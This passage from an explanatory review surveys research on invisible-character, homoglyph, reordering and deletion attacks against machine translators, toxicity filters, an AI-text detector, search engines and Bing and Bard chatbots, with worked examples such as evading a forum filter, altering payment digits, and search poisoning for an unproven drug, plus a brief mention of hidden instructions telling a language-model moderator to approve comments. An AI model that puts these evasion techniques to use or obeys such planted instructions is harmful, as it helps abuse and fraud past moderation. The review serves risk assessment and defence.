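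Missing words are harder to notice than strange ones. *Fall of Giants* describes how words can go missing in a system that discards those outside its vocabulary. If zero-width characters break up the word *hate* in "I hate this album", the model receives only *I this album* and may produce a smooth sentence that doesn't mention hatred. In Boucher's invisible-character example, the translation of "The technology is there to do it" left out "is there to do it", but it also repeated a phrase about the environment and contained the broken word *chnologie*, so a reader would probably become suspicious.

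Gibberish is the result least likely to deceive a reader. When Boucher stored "A black box in your car?" in reverse order, the output was mostly the letters *a c h* repeated. Deletions turned "This really is a must for our nation" into a French sentence calling something named *réalyya* a must for the birth of love. A reader would notice the invented word, which comes from *really* and the extra letters inside it, but could still believe the rest.

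Boucher and colleagues did not count how often each type of error occurred, so their BLEU results do not show how much of the damage users would notice. This matters for judging the risk, because gibberish mainly makes a translator useless, while a fluent error can lead someone to act on false information.

### An account number and a company name

The attacker in the earlier payment example doesn't need to run a search, because putting a right-to-left override before the reversed digits is enough. The English text then displays 1234, but the model copies 4321 into the French sentence, as it would any other number.

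The model correctly translated the stored text here. A more capable model would not necessarily do better. To translate the displayed text instead, either the software would have to work out the displayed order before translation, or the model would have to recognize the direction control and apply it correctly. In a long sentence, the mismatch would lower the BLEU score by only a few points.

Boucher points out that digits suit this attack because they still make a valid number when reordered, whereas a reversed word is usually nonsense. But reordering alone cannot introduce new digits, so a thief would need an account whose number is a rearrangement of the one the payer expects. Many account numbers also include check digits, which would expose most rearrangements. Amounts, dates and medicine doses usually have no such protection, so reordering them could do more harm.

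In 2021, Google Translate correctly translated *paypal* from English to Russian as "PayPal". After Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin a with a Cyrillic а, it returned *папа*, an informal Russian word for "father".

The researchers discuss this example alongside unknown tokens, and add that the software around a model may copy unknown words into the output. Neither idea explains the result well. A copied word would still contain the Latin letters *p*, *y* and *l*, and the Cyrillic а is an ordinary letter for a model that writes Russian. More likely, the changed letter kept the tokenizer from matching the name, and the model then formed a Russian word from the fragments. The researchers translated the word on its own, so the example does not show whether a full sentence about a payment would have given the model enough context to recover.

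### Google Translate and Microsoft Azure

Boucher and colleagues also ran the automated search on Google Translate and Microsoft Azure's translation service. These services charge for use, so the researchers limited the test to 20 sentences per service and three rounds of search instead of ten, or about 130 requests for each altered sentence instead of 350. They kept each input under 50 characters, although Azure accepted up to 10,000. All four classes of invisible change reduced translation quality on both services, and the paper again gives the BLEU results only as charts.

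Testing twenty sentences is enough to show that the services were vulnerable, but too few to measure how vulnerable with any precision. If an attack spoiled 10 out of 20 randomly chosen sentences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The short inputs add to the uncertainty, because five changes can touch more than half the words in a sentence of eight or nine, and a single wrong word can halve its BLEU score, as the example with *cash* showed. The test therefore cannot reliably rank the four classes or show whether Google or Microsoft did better. Both companies may also have changed their systems since 2021.

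The researchers then sent the sentences made for Google to Azure, and those made for Azure to Google. BLEU fell again, and the researchers called the examples "meaningfully effective" against the other service. If this holds more widely, an attacker could prepare a damaging text on one translator and use it on another without sending hundreds of suspicious requests to the real target.

The transfer test did not compare the search's examples with random changes of the same class and number, however, so it cannot show whether the search had discovered weaknesses that the two services share. Boucher notes that randomly placed changes are often effective as well, so the result may only mean that both services handled unusual characters badly wherever they appeared. An attacker would benefit either way, since random changes are even easier to make.

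### Zero-width spaces in abusive tweets

*Fall of Giants* tested commercial translation services on a larger scale, but with only one invisible character and one language pair. The researchers translated 1,094 hateful English tweets into Italian with services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used a free sentiment-analysis program to find the negative words. In one version of each tweet, they put one zero-width space in the middle of every negative word. In a heavier version, they put one between all the letters of those words. They didn't search for the most damaging positions.

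The damage was measured as the BLEU score between each service's translation of the altered tweet and its own translation of the original. A score of 1 means the two translations were the same.

| Service | Median BLEU, one space per negative word | Median BLEU, spaces between all letters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| IBM | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft | 0.47 | 0.34 |

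These values cannot be compared with the scores from the Fairseq test, which used human translations as the reference. Even the machine translation of an unaltered sentence rarely matches a human one exactly. The values here are measured against the service's own earlier translation, so any change in wording lowers the score, even a switch to an equally good synonym. The medians also don't show the worst cases. Amazon and IBM translated at least half of the tweets identically after the lighter change, but some of the other translations may have changed considerably.

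All four services received the same tweets, so the differences between them are still informative. With one zero-width space per negative word, Google's and Microsoft's translations usually changed, while Amazon's and IBM's usually did not. Simple removal of the spaces cannot explain this resistance, because it would also have protected Amazon and IBM from the heavier version. The researchers suggest that all four services may process text letter by letter, but say they cannot explain why only two withstood the lighter change.

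In one example of how an abuser might benefit, Google Translate turned an altered version of "I wanna kill you" into *ti voglio bene*, an affectionate Italian phrase that the researchers translate as "I love you". The stored sentence had 31 characters, compared with 16 visible ones, or one extra for every gap between them. The main test made lighter changes, altering only negative words. The researchers had not aimed for this translation, and they stress that an attacker using their method cannot control the output.

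The researchers have in mind uses such as deceiving a moderator who relies on the translation, as a threat that reads as affection would. Boucher and colleagues describe a similar danger on a larger scale, in which a government incites violence in a language that a social media company's staff do not speak. In these cases almost any harmless translation will do, so the attacker does not need to control the output. Payment fraud is harder because it requires one particular wrong translation.

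### Newer translators and less common languages

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how invisible characters, reorderings or deletions affect translators built on large language models. The closest evidence comes from studies of visible errors, which suggest that newer systems are much sturdier. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared older translation models with recent multilingual models and large language models. The recent ones coped far better with many types of noise, including misspellings and abbreviations, even when they were no better on clean text. The large language models also did better on social media posts. The developers of the open models tested had not used any special technique to achieve this.

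This makes it unlikely that today's best translation systems would fail as easily as the 2021 Fairseq model. But resistance to misspellings may not fully carry over to hidden characters, because web training text contains many misspellings but few zero-width spaces inside English words.

Other tests with typing errors suggest that the effect depends on how much detail the task requires. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that at a noise level of 70%, the accuracy of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, on mathematics problems in several languages fell from about 40% to 27%. On a multilingual version of the entailment task, even OLMo, a family trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 percentage points at the highest noise level. Larger models generally did better but still lost accuracy. Translation resembles the mathematics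 problems in that a system needs every number and name in a sentence to translate it correctly, whereas it can often choose the right entailment label from the gist.

The closest studies of homoglyphs use characters that may look slightly different from the originals, so they don't test completely invisible changes. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) tests translators on such substitutions, including in Russian text, and compares ordinary models with models that receive pictures of the text. The paper predicts that the picture-based models will be more robust, because a changed character can make an ordinary tokenizer split a word into very different pieces. *Vision-fused Attack* (2024) describes an attack on neural translators that changes at most one character in each word and uses image comparison to select sentences that still look similar to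 the originals.

Evidence is also missing for languages with little training data. The tests on invisible changes covered translation from English into French, Italian and Russian, all of which have plenty. A model with less data might be worse at guessing a damaged word from its context. But Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner in ordinary spelling, so a model trained on Persian may have learned to handle it better than a model trained mostly on English. The same character could therefore damage translation in some languages but not others, so each language would need its own tests.

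## Do toxic-content classifiers miss perturbed abuse?

Hidden changes can make a toxic-content classifier miss abuse that any reader would recognize. In tests from 2021, a few such changes per sentence made an open IBM model miss most toxic sentences, and Google's Perspective service also caught fewer. But invisible characters had no effect on the IBM model. Most of the disguised abuse researchers have collected online uses visibly altered spellings, so hidden characters are only part of what a filter must handle.

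### From a score to a decision

Developers train a toxicity classifier on human-labelled comments, and it then scores each new text from 0 to 1. On Perspective's scale, 0 means "healthy" and 1 means "very toxic", according to *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018). A toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave a discussion.

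IBM's *Toxic Comment Classifier* gives each comment six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. In its sample output, "I would like to punch you" scores 0.98 for toxicity, 0.86 for threat and 0.11 for insult, while an apology scores 0.0003 for toxicity. The scores need not add up to 1, because a comment can be both toxic and threatening.

Inside a typical classifier, the last layer produces a number *z*, which is positive when the model leans towards "toxic". A standard formula turns it into a score:

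score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The score has no effect until the operator sets a threshold. Suppose a forum removes comments that score 0.9 or more, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator, and publishes the rest. Boucher and colleagues give the example "You are a coward and a fool", which a classifier scored at 0.968, so the forum would remove it. After five deletions the score was 0.082, so the forum would publish the insult without anyone checking it. *z* fell from about 3.4 to −2.4 (a *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5). A fall in the score to 0.85 would have mattered much less, because a moderator would still have seen the comment.

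Lowering the threshold to catch the altered insult is a poor remedy, because the forum would have to act on every comment that scores 0.08 or more, and many of those would be harmless. wagesj45 warns in the documentation for *toxic-comment-classifier*, a small open model, that its score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic. Each operator therefore has to test thresholds on its own comments.

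### IBM's classifier and Perspective

For the IBM test, Boucher and colleagues took 250 sentences labelled as toxic from a collection of Wikipedia comments. They used the same automated search as for translation, with up to five changes per sentence and access to the model's probabilities. The search took 18 seconds per sentence on average, far less than for translation. Because IBM released the model for free, an attacker could run the whole search on their own computer, and a website that used the model would receive only the finished comment.

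Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions all made the model miss toxic sentences, with losses of up to 75%. The wording is unclear about whether this means three quarters of the original detections or 75 percentage points. A model that caught 90 of 100 unaltered toxic sentences would catch about 22 after losing three quarters of its detections, or 15 after a drop of 75 percentage points. On either reading, the model missed most of the abuse in the worst case. Invisible characters made no difference at any number tested.

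The researchers repeated the experiment on Perspective with 50 sentences. Perspective also missed more abuse as the number of changes grew. The results for each class appear only as lines on a chart, but the researchers state that every system in the study, including Perspective, was vulnerable to at least three of the four classes. Fifty sentences are too few to give a precise rate. If an attack hid 25 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

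An attacker has to send requests to Google to find changes that work on Perspective, but the number of requests would not have stood out. The whole experiment needed roughly 350,000, at about 350 per altered sentence across four classes and five budgets. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 500 million requests Perspective was handling each day by 2021, as OODA Loop reported.

People who post abuse usually have less information than the researchers did, because they can see whether a comment appears but not its score. Hiding the score makes it harder to find a change that evades the filter, but the entailment experiment described earlier suggests that it would not stop a patient attacker who could keep trying.

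### Why invisible characters failed against IBM's model

Boucher and colleagues think this exception arose either because the training data contained such characters or, more likely, because the tokenizer discards them. They suggest the same two causes for their other BERT-type models.

The model's design strongly supports the tokenizer explanation. IBM built it on the uncased English version of BERT, using code from Hugging Face. BERT's cleaning step deletes all three zero-width characters in the test, so the model received the same tokens for the altered sentence as for the original and could not have given a different score.

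Training data cannot explain the result if IBM used BERT's standard tokenizer throughout, because the tokenizer would have stripped the characters from the training comments too. A model that had only learned to handle stray characters should also still be affected by some of them, but this one was completely immune. The other two BERT-type models were just as unaffected, although their developers had trained them on different data.

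A developer who rebuilt the same filter on a byte-level model such as RoBERTa could lose this protection even with the same training comments, because it does not depend on what the model learned about abuse.

The published insult is an example of a change that cleaning does not undo. The paper does not name the classifier that produced the two scores, but if it was IBM's, cleaning would have removed the backspaces and left the five extra letters. The model would then have received *you akre aq acoward and a fovjol*. Neither *coward* nor *fool* appears as a word in that text, and little else marks it as an insult.

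The example is less of a threat on a real website than in the test, because a browser may ignore the backspaces and show the extra letters. Readers would then see a badly misspelled insult. The fall from 96.8% to 8.2% therefore comes from the type of change least likely to stay hidden on a forum. Homoglyphs don't have this problem, and IBM's model also missed abuse that contained them.

### Disguises that people can see

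Once BERT's tokenizer has removed the control characters, a deletion or reordering attack is just a spelling mistake, so earlier research on visible misspellings is also relevant to hidden changes. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) showed that slightly altering abusive phrases could bring Perspective's scores very low while keeping the meaning clear.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested how much damage an abuser could do without seeing any classifier scores. They used a public collection of 1.8 million labelled comments to find the 50,000 words most associated with toxicity. When one of these words appeared in a test comment, they scrambled its inner letters, replaced some letters with lookalikes or swapped it for a similarly spelled word. They also added distractors, harmless phrases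 copied from elsewhere in the comment. Many of their lookalikes were easy to spot, such as a reversed R or a dollar sign for S.

The table gives the recall of a BERT classifier, which is the share of toxic comments that it caught.

| Changes to the test comments | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Distractors only | 0.882 | 0.650 |
| Altered words only | 0.608 | 0.313 |
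| Both | 0.604 | 0.342 |

Altered words caused nearly all of the drop in performance. Distractors only dilute the toxic words, but altering a word can make it unrecognizable to the model. A simpler classifier that counted whole words did even worse, with its recall on Wikipedia comments falling from 0.822 to 0.344.

The losses are smaller than the 75% in the IBM test, but the two attacks are hard to compare. Kurita and colleagues made their changes blindly and altered every listed word, while Boucher and colleagues made at most five changes and kept the best of hundreds of attempts. The blind attack may be more worrying, because anyone can copy it and it leaves no record of failed attempts.

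Kurita and colleagues also tested whether people still found the altered comments toxic. Ten native speakers rated the altered and original versions of 200 comments, and their toxicity ratings did not differ significantly. But half of the comments were harmless to begin with, so the test could have missed a modest drop in toxicity among the other half.

The weakness comes partly from the training data. Kurita and colleagues point out that people wrote the training comments where no toxicity filter was in place, so they had no reason to disguise their insults. The comments therefore contain many accidental misspellings but few deliberate evasions.

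*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of more than two million word forms from social media and from collections of abusive posts. People hyphenate words ("mus-lim"), repeat letters, replace letters with digits ("suic1de") or use spellings that sound the same. Some alterations, such as "democRATs", add an insult rather than hide a word. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the words in a text with such spellings, Perspective's accuracy dropped by nearly 10%. They chose the words at random, so many of the altered words probably had little effect on the score.

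Nearly all of these disguises are visible. But the database groups words by sound, so it was not designed to find zero-width spaces or perfect lookalikes, and it cannot show how rare they are. It does suggest that people who want to get past a filter often manage with an ordinary keyboard. Seth and colleagues also describe most changes to text as perceptible, and show tweets in which users had altered words to avoid Twitter's detection of sensitive content.

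Altered spellings can also be a sign of negative content. In November 2021, 46% of the tweets that Le and colleagues found by searching for "vaccine" were negative, compared with 61% when they included altered spellings. The figures for "democrats" were 67% and 87%. A filter could therefore treat altered spellings as a warning sign. *Perturbations in the Wild*, a related paper from 2022, reports that training a BERT classifier on altered spellings written by people improved its performance on toxic text that contains them.

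The tokenizer matters for visible changes too. Seth and colleagues altered 2,000 Wikipedia comments and ran them through Detoxify, a BERT-based toxicity classifier. Adding accents to letters barely affected the classifier because its tokenizer removed almost all of them. Lookalike letters from other scripts hurt its performance much more, even though the researchers had used a model to filter out words that people could no longer read.

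Sometimes a filter returns no score. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested altered hateful tweets on two detectors, Perspective and HateSonar. Perspective rejected some heavily altered tweets because it misidentified them as being in a language it did not support. If a website publishes whatever the filter can't score, this abuse gets through.

### A similar weakness in a detector of AI-written text

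Homoglyphs can still mislead a related kind of classifier, a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced letters in AI-written English texts with homoglyphs. When they replaced 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, the detector missed 13% of the texts. Replacing 20% lowered the detection rate from 100% to 59%, and replacing more made almost no further difference.

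Creanga and Dinu suggest that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. RoBERTa's byte-level vocabulary can represent any character, so homoglyphs could give it rare tokens but not unknown ones.

These percentages may not carry over to toxicity filters. The detector seems to rely on patterns spread across a whole text. When Creanga and Dinu tried replacing single words, they found no useful substitution in 49 of 50 samples. An insult usually depends on one or two words, so a toxicity filter might fail after a handful of changes, whereas fooling this detector took dozens. But a toxic comment may contain several insults, and an attacker who missed one could still be caught.

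The detector was also unreliable on unaltered text. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-made. A threshold of 0.9999 removed those false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of the AI-written texts. A better-calibrated classifier could respond differently to homoglyphs, and the main experiments used only this detector and English text. Creanga and Dinu also tried homoglyphs on a second detector, which works from the verbs in a text. Replacing 30% of the characters changed 70% of the verbs it extracted, but that detector was little better than guessing even without homoglyphs.

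### After Perspective

Much of the evidence on commercial filters concerns Perspective, a service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. It will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Google also retrained Perspective over the years, so the tests from 2017, 2021 and 2023 may describe three different models.

Some website operators are replacing Google's Perspective API with large language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one participant asks whether to switch to a general-purpose model, and another recommends combining AI with automated rules. A third had found an older Gemini model inadequate for their community. The participants did not compare how well the options handle disguised text.

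None of the toxicity experiments described here used a large language model as the moderator, so their results may not apply to one. The closest evidence comes from Seth and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to restore 1,000 altered words that people had found legible. Its accuracy fell as the share of altered letters rose. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and it was given each word without a surrounding sentence.

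A current model would probably do better on common insults. The experiment with homework exercises showed that chatbots can restore a damaged word when the rest of the text makes it obvious, and the missing letter in "You are a c_ward" is easy to guess. Context helps less with a new slur, a coded term or the name of the person under attack. A model might misread such a word and judge the sentence harmless.

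Using a language model as the moderator also creates a risk that a simple classifier does not have, because a comment could contain hidden instructions telling the model to approve it. In the trivia test by Graves, models without tools or hints rarely followed hidden instructions, but the test did not involve moderation, and a person who posts thousands of comments needs only a few to get through.

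### Innocent text with unusual characters

If a forum blocked every comment that contains an invisible character or a letter from another alphabet, it would stop many hidden changes but also block legitimate comments. Persian writers need the zero-width non-joiner for ordinary spelling. Many emoji contain zero-width joiners, which combine several symbols into one picture. An English comment may quote a Russian name or use a Greek letter in a formula.

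Because disguised abuse is rare, most alarms would be false. Suppose an English-language forum receives 100,000 comments a day, of which 2,000 contain such characters for ordinary reasons and 20 contain a disguised insult. Even if the rule catches all 20 insults, 99% of the comments it blocks will be innocent. On a multilingual forum, the share would be even higher. Operators can write narrower rules, such as one against mixing alphabets within a word, which a later section evaluates.

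Disguised spelling does not prove abuse. Someone who writes "suic1de" may be hiding a threat from a filter, or may be trying to talk about their own distress on a platform that removes posts with the usual spelling. Blocking every post with the disguised spelling would also silence people who need help.

Toxicity filters already wrongly flag many harmless texts without any such rule. The 2017 test of Perspective also found high scores for harmless phrases, and *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* describes a common cause. Putting "not" before an insult reverses its meaning, but the filter may still give the phrase a high score because it contains the insulting word.

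The figures from Kurita and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the problem. They set each model's threshold to give the best F1 score on the training data. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged comments that are really toxic:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On unaltered Wikipedia comments, BERT had a recall of 0.914 and an F1 score of 0.685, which implies a precision of about 0.55. This means about 45 of every 100 comments it flagged were not labeled toxic. Lowering the threshold further to catch disguised abuse would increase that number.

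### What user reports and human review still catch

The target of an insult can still read it after a hidden change, and can report it. If the report goes straight to a human moderator, the classifier's mistake no longer matters, because the moderator sees the same words. Moderators can usually recognize visibly disguised insults too, since most remain readable.

A user report comes only after someone has read the abuse, and some harmful posts reach only people who approve of them. For example, members of a group planning to harass someone have no reason to report each other, so a filter may be the only check on their posts.

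Human review also depends on which comments reach a reviewer. In the forum with three score ranges, moderators see only comments that score between 0.5 and 0.9, so a disguised insult that scores 0.08 never reaches them. If the forum sorts user reports by toxicity score, the insult goes to the bottom even after the victim reports it. An operator can reduce both problems by reviewing reports in order of arrival and checking a random sample of low-scoring comments.

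A post is harder to judge for a moderator who can't read its language, because the hidden characters that lowered its toxicity score can also spoil the machine translation.

Removing an abusive post may not remove its copies. If a platform finds duplicates by comparing stored characters, an abuser can make a different invisible change to each copy so that a moderator's decision about one does not apply to the others. Readers would have to report each copy separately unless the platform converts them to a common form before comparing them.

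## How can invisible changes hide a web page or bring it up in search?

An invisible change to a web page can keep it out of ordinary search results, and the same change to a query can bring that page to the top. Tests published in 2023 showed both effects on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, a program that companies use to search their own websites and documents. Google ignored two invisible characters but not a third. Many AI systems now find documents by comparing meanings instead of words, and hidden characters can mislead some of them too.

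### How a search engine looks up a word

A search engine can't read billions of pages each time someone enters a query. It reads them in advance and builds an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. Suppose the web has only three pages:

- Page 1: *dog food*
- Page 2: *cat and dog*
- Page 3: *dog bites man*, with a Cyrillic о in *dog*

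An engine that takes no precautions builds this index:

| Word | Pages |
|---|---|
| and | 2 |
| bites | 3 |
| cat | 2 |
| dog, in Latin letters | 1, 2 |
| dog, with a Cyrillic о | 3 |
| food | 1 |
| man | 3 |

The index stores *dog* and the same word spelled with a Cyrillic о as different words, even though only one letter differs. Someone who types *dog* on an English keyboard therefore gets pages 1 and 2 but not page 3, while a query with the Cyrillic о returns only page 3.

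A search for *bites* still finds page 3, so the page is only partly hidden. To hide a page from every query, its author has to alter every word people might search for.

An engine also has to rank the pages it finds, and many engines give rare words more weight. In BM25, a common ranking formula, the weight of a word is

ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)),

where *N* is the number of pages in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word. In an index of a million pages, a drug name that appears on 10,000 of them has a weight of 4.6. An altered version that appears on only three has a weight of 12.6. If someone asks whether the drug works and the query contains the altered name, that name will count for far more than the other words and push those three pages up the list. BM25 also takes account of how often a word appears on a page and how long the page is, and commercial web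 engines use many other signals.

### Copying a name into a search box

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, describe a fraud that combines altered pages with an altered query. A seller of an unproven drug sets up several websites that praise it and makes the same invisible change to its name on all of them. Once search engines have indexed the sites, the seller advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. A cautious reader copies the name into a search box to check the drug. The engine returns only the seller's sites, because no others contain that exact string, and the reader concludes that most of the web supports the seller's claims.

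Genuine medical websites, which would normally be hard for the seller to outrank, don't compete here because they contain only the normal spelling. If the change works on all the popular search engines, the seller also doesn't need to know which one the reader will use.

The fraud fails with readers who type the drug's name themselves or go straight to a source they trust. It works well with long, unfamiliar drug names because people prefer to copy them. The seller needs to deceive only some readers, and the others will see nothing suspicious. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode* points out that regulators who type the name normally are unlikely to find the pages. Regulators might still find them by searching for the disease, unless the seller has altered that word too.

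Hiding a page can be useful even if nobody copies an altered query. Boucher and colleagues give the example of legal documents such as court disclosures and patents. Someone who has to publish such a document but would prefer that nobody read it could make it hard to find in search while leaving it readable.

### Disruption, hiding and surfacing

The researchers measure these effects with three scores. *S*(*x*) is the first page of results for a normal query *x*, *x*′ is the altered query and *u*′ is an altered web page.

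- Disruption is the share of normal results that disappear when the query is altered: 1 − |*S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*x*′)| / |*S*(*x*)|. The top of the fraction counts the results that appear on both lists.
- Hiding is 1 if the normal query fails to return the altered page, so that *u*′ is not in *S*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.
- Surfacing is 1 if the altered query returns the altered page, so that *u*′ is in *S*(*x*′), and 0 otherwise.

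If a normal query gives ten results and only one of them still appears after the change, disruption is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Hiding and surfacing are yes-or-no scores for a single page, so their averages over many pages are success rates. The fraud with the drug name needs high scores for both hiding and surfacing.

Disruption measures change in the results, not loss of quality, because an equally good page may have replaced each one that disappeared. The hiding score counts only the first ten results, so a page in eleventh place is treated as hidden. That is reasonable for casual users, but a determined investigator would look further.

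### A perturbed copy of Simple Wikipedia

To test the engines, Boucher and colleagues used a normal copy and seven altered copies of Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in easy English that then had 224,219 articles. Three of the altered copies had an invisible character (a zero-width space, a zero-width non-joiner or a zero-width joiner) between all neighbouring characters. A fourth replaced each character with a random homoglyph, and a fifth stored the text backwards behind a right-to-left override. The last two used deletions, adding an X followed by a backspace or a delete character.

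These changes are much more numerous than the one to five per sentence in the translation tests. They show whether an engine can handle a type of change at all, but not how few changes an attacker needs.

The researchers ran Elasticsearch on their own computers and indexed every version of the whole encyclopedia. They could not load text directly into Google or Bing, so they put all eight versions of 100 randomly chosen articles on a public website and asked both companies to index it. After a year, some pages were still missing from Google. Bing indexed even fewer, although the researchers launched a second copy of the site and combined the results. Their chart shows that Bing indexed no more than about 70 pages for any version, so small differences between its scores mean little.

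For the hiding test, the researchers searched for each article's normal title among the pages altered in one particular way. For the surfacing test, they searched the whole test site for the altered title. An altered page therefore competed with other versions of the same article, but not with the rest of the web.

### Results by engine

The table gives the average scores, which Boucher reports in a series of charts.

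| Change | Google: hiding | Google: surfacing | Bing: hiding | Bing: surfacing | Elasticsearch: hiding | Elasticsearch: surfacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Zero-width space | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Homoglyphs | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.99 |
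| Reordering | 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Deletion (backspace) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Deletion (delete) | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.99 |

Google found nearly all the pages that contained joiners or non-joiners, so it probably removes these characters before it builds its index. The zero-width space hid every page, possibly because it marks breaks between words, while joiners and non-joiners normally occur inside them. An engine may treat the zero-width space like a normal space and cut *dog* into *d*, *o* and *g*.

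Bing showed little sign of a defence against these changes. Normal queries missed every page that contained invisible characters or homoglyphs, and most pages with reorderings or deletions. Altered queries usually found the matching pages, except for those with deletions.

Homoglyphs and reorderings scored at least 0.7 on both measures on all three engines, so they would suit a fraudster who doesn't know which engine the reader will use. Deletions would be a poor choice because most browsers show traces of them and because they rarely surfaced on Google.

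The researchers chose the homoglyphs at random, so some probably looked odd to a reader. An engine might also convert only the most common lookalikes, such as the Cyrillic а, back to Latin letters. Such an engine would fail a test with random replacements but could still resist a more careful attacker. The researchers repeated the test on Elasticsearch with homoglyphs they had picked by hand for close resemblance, and the scores were the same. They did not repeat it on Google or Bing.

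In Elasticsearch, adding zero-width spaces hid every page, but a query full of zero-width spaces never found the page with the same change. Boucher and colleagues infer that the engine ignores zero-width spaces in queries, but another of their tests contradicts this. When they added a random number of zero-width spaces to the article titles only, the altered queries found their pages 99% of the time, while the normal queries found almost none. If the engine ignored the character in queries, both would have given the same results.

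A better explanation is that Elasticsearch splits words at zero-width spaces, so a fully altered page and the query both become lists of single letters. Almost every article contains a *d*, an *o* and a *g*, so the query barely distinguishes the article about dogs from 224,219 others. If only the titles are altered, single letters are rarer in the index and can lead to the right page.

The researchers tested only version 8.5.3 of Elasticsearch. Its operators can choose how it splits and cleans text, so another installation may behave differently. Google and Bing may also have changed since the tests. Boucher and colleagues notified both companies before publishing, and a later section describes what Google changed.

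### A trap in the summary table

For the zero-width non-joiner, the surfacing score is 0.45 for Google and 0.99 for Elasticsearch. The researchers' summary table instead lists +6% for Google and +1% for Elasticsearch, because it gives each score as a change from the score for normal pages. Its caption equates larger numbers with more successful attacks, which makes Google look more vulnerable.

A change near zero means only that altered pages surface about as often as normal ones. On Elasticsearch and Bing, normal pages surface nearly every time, so altered pages cannot surface much more often. For reorderings on Bing, the altered query found the altered page every time, so the small change of +2% does not mean that reorderings are harmless there.

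On Google, even a search for an article's normal title returned the normal version only 39% of the time. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated this version and the two versions with joiners and non-joiners as duplicates and showed one at random. The scores roughly fit this explanation. If Google always showed exactly one of the three, their surfacing scores would add up to 1. They add up to 1.18, so Google would have to show two of them occasionally.

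### Altered queries on the open web

The test site shows how an engine handles pages an attacker has prepared. Boucher and colleagues also tested how altered queries affect ordinary results. They took 100 questions from a public collection, inserted between one and nine changes at random positions, and searched the whole web. The table shows the disruption with nine changes.

| Change | Google | Bing |
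|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Deletion (delete) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Zero-width space | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Reordering | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Some results could have changed by chance between two searches, but this probably happened rarely on Google, where the joiner's disruption score was 0.02. Except for reorderings, a single change often did little, probably because it landed in an unimportant word. On Google, three reorderings left only about one normal result in ten, a disruption of about 0.9.

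The researchers also examined the 26,404 results that appeared only for altered queries. Wikipedia, ResearchGate and Quora were the most common sources, so many users would have seen ordinary but less relevant pages. The researchers did not check whether any pages were malicious.

The five most frequent results all came from Bing in response to reordered queries. Four had addresses, titles or text with hyphens, underscores or spaces between the letters, and the fifth was a damaged PDF on a NASA website. One page appeared for 74 different queries. Bing probably broke the queries into single letters and looked for pages full of single letters, much as Elasticsearch seems to have done with zero-width spaces. If so, an altered query can bring up a page whose author never intended it to match.

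### Bing's chatbot and Google's Bard

Search companies were adding chatbots to their engines when Boucher and colleagues ran these tests. Microsoft's Bing chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google's was called Bard. Both listed web sources for their answers. The researchers gave each chatbot the normal and altered titles of the articles on their test site, starting a new conversation each time, and used the disruption score to compare the sources.

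They used chrF, a score based on the short runs of characters that two texts share, to compare the answers themselves. The table gives the fall in chrF in percentage points, and each range covers several types of change.

| Change | Bing: disruption of sources | Bing: fall in chrF | Bard: disruption of sources | Bard: fall in chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.00 | 92 | 1.00 | 94 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.93 | 85 | 1.00 | 88 |
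| Invisible characters | 0.18–0.27 | 30–36 | 0.23–0.37 | 52–61 |
| Deletions | 0.33–0.35 | 39–40 | 0.36–0.40 | 61–62 |

Reorderings and homoglyphs changed nearly everything, which is unsurprising because they reversed or replaced every letter of a short title. The smaller scores are harder to interpret because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. The published figures imply that the normal titles had a disruption of exactly 0, so the researchers may have compared each normal reply with itself instead of with a second reply to the same title. If so, some of the disruption from invisible characters would be ordinary variation.

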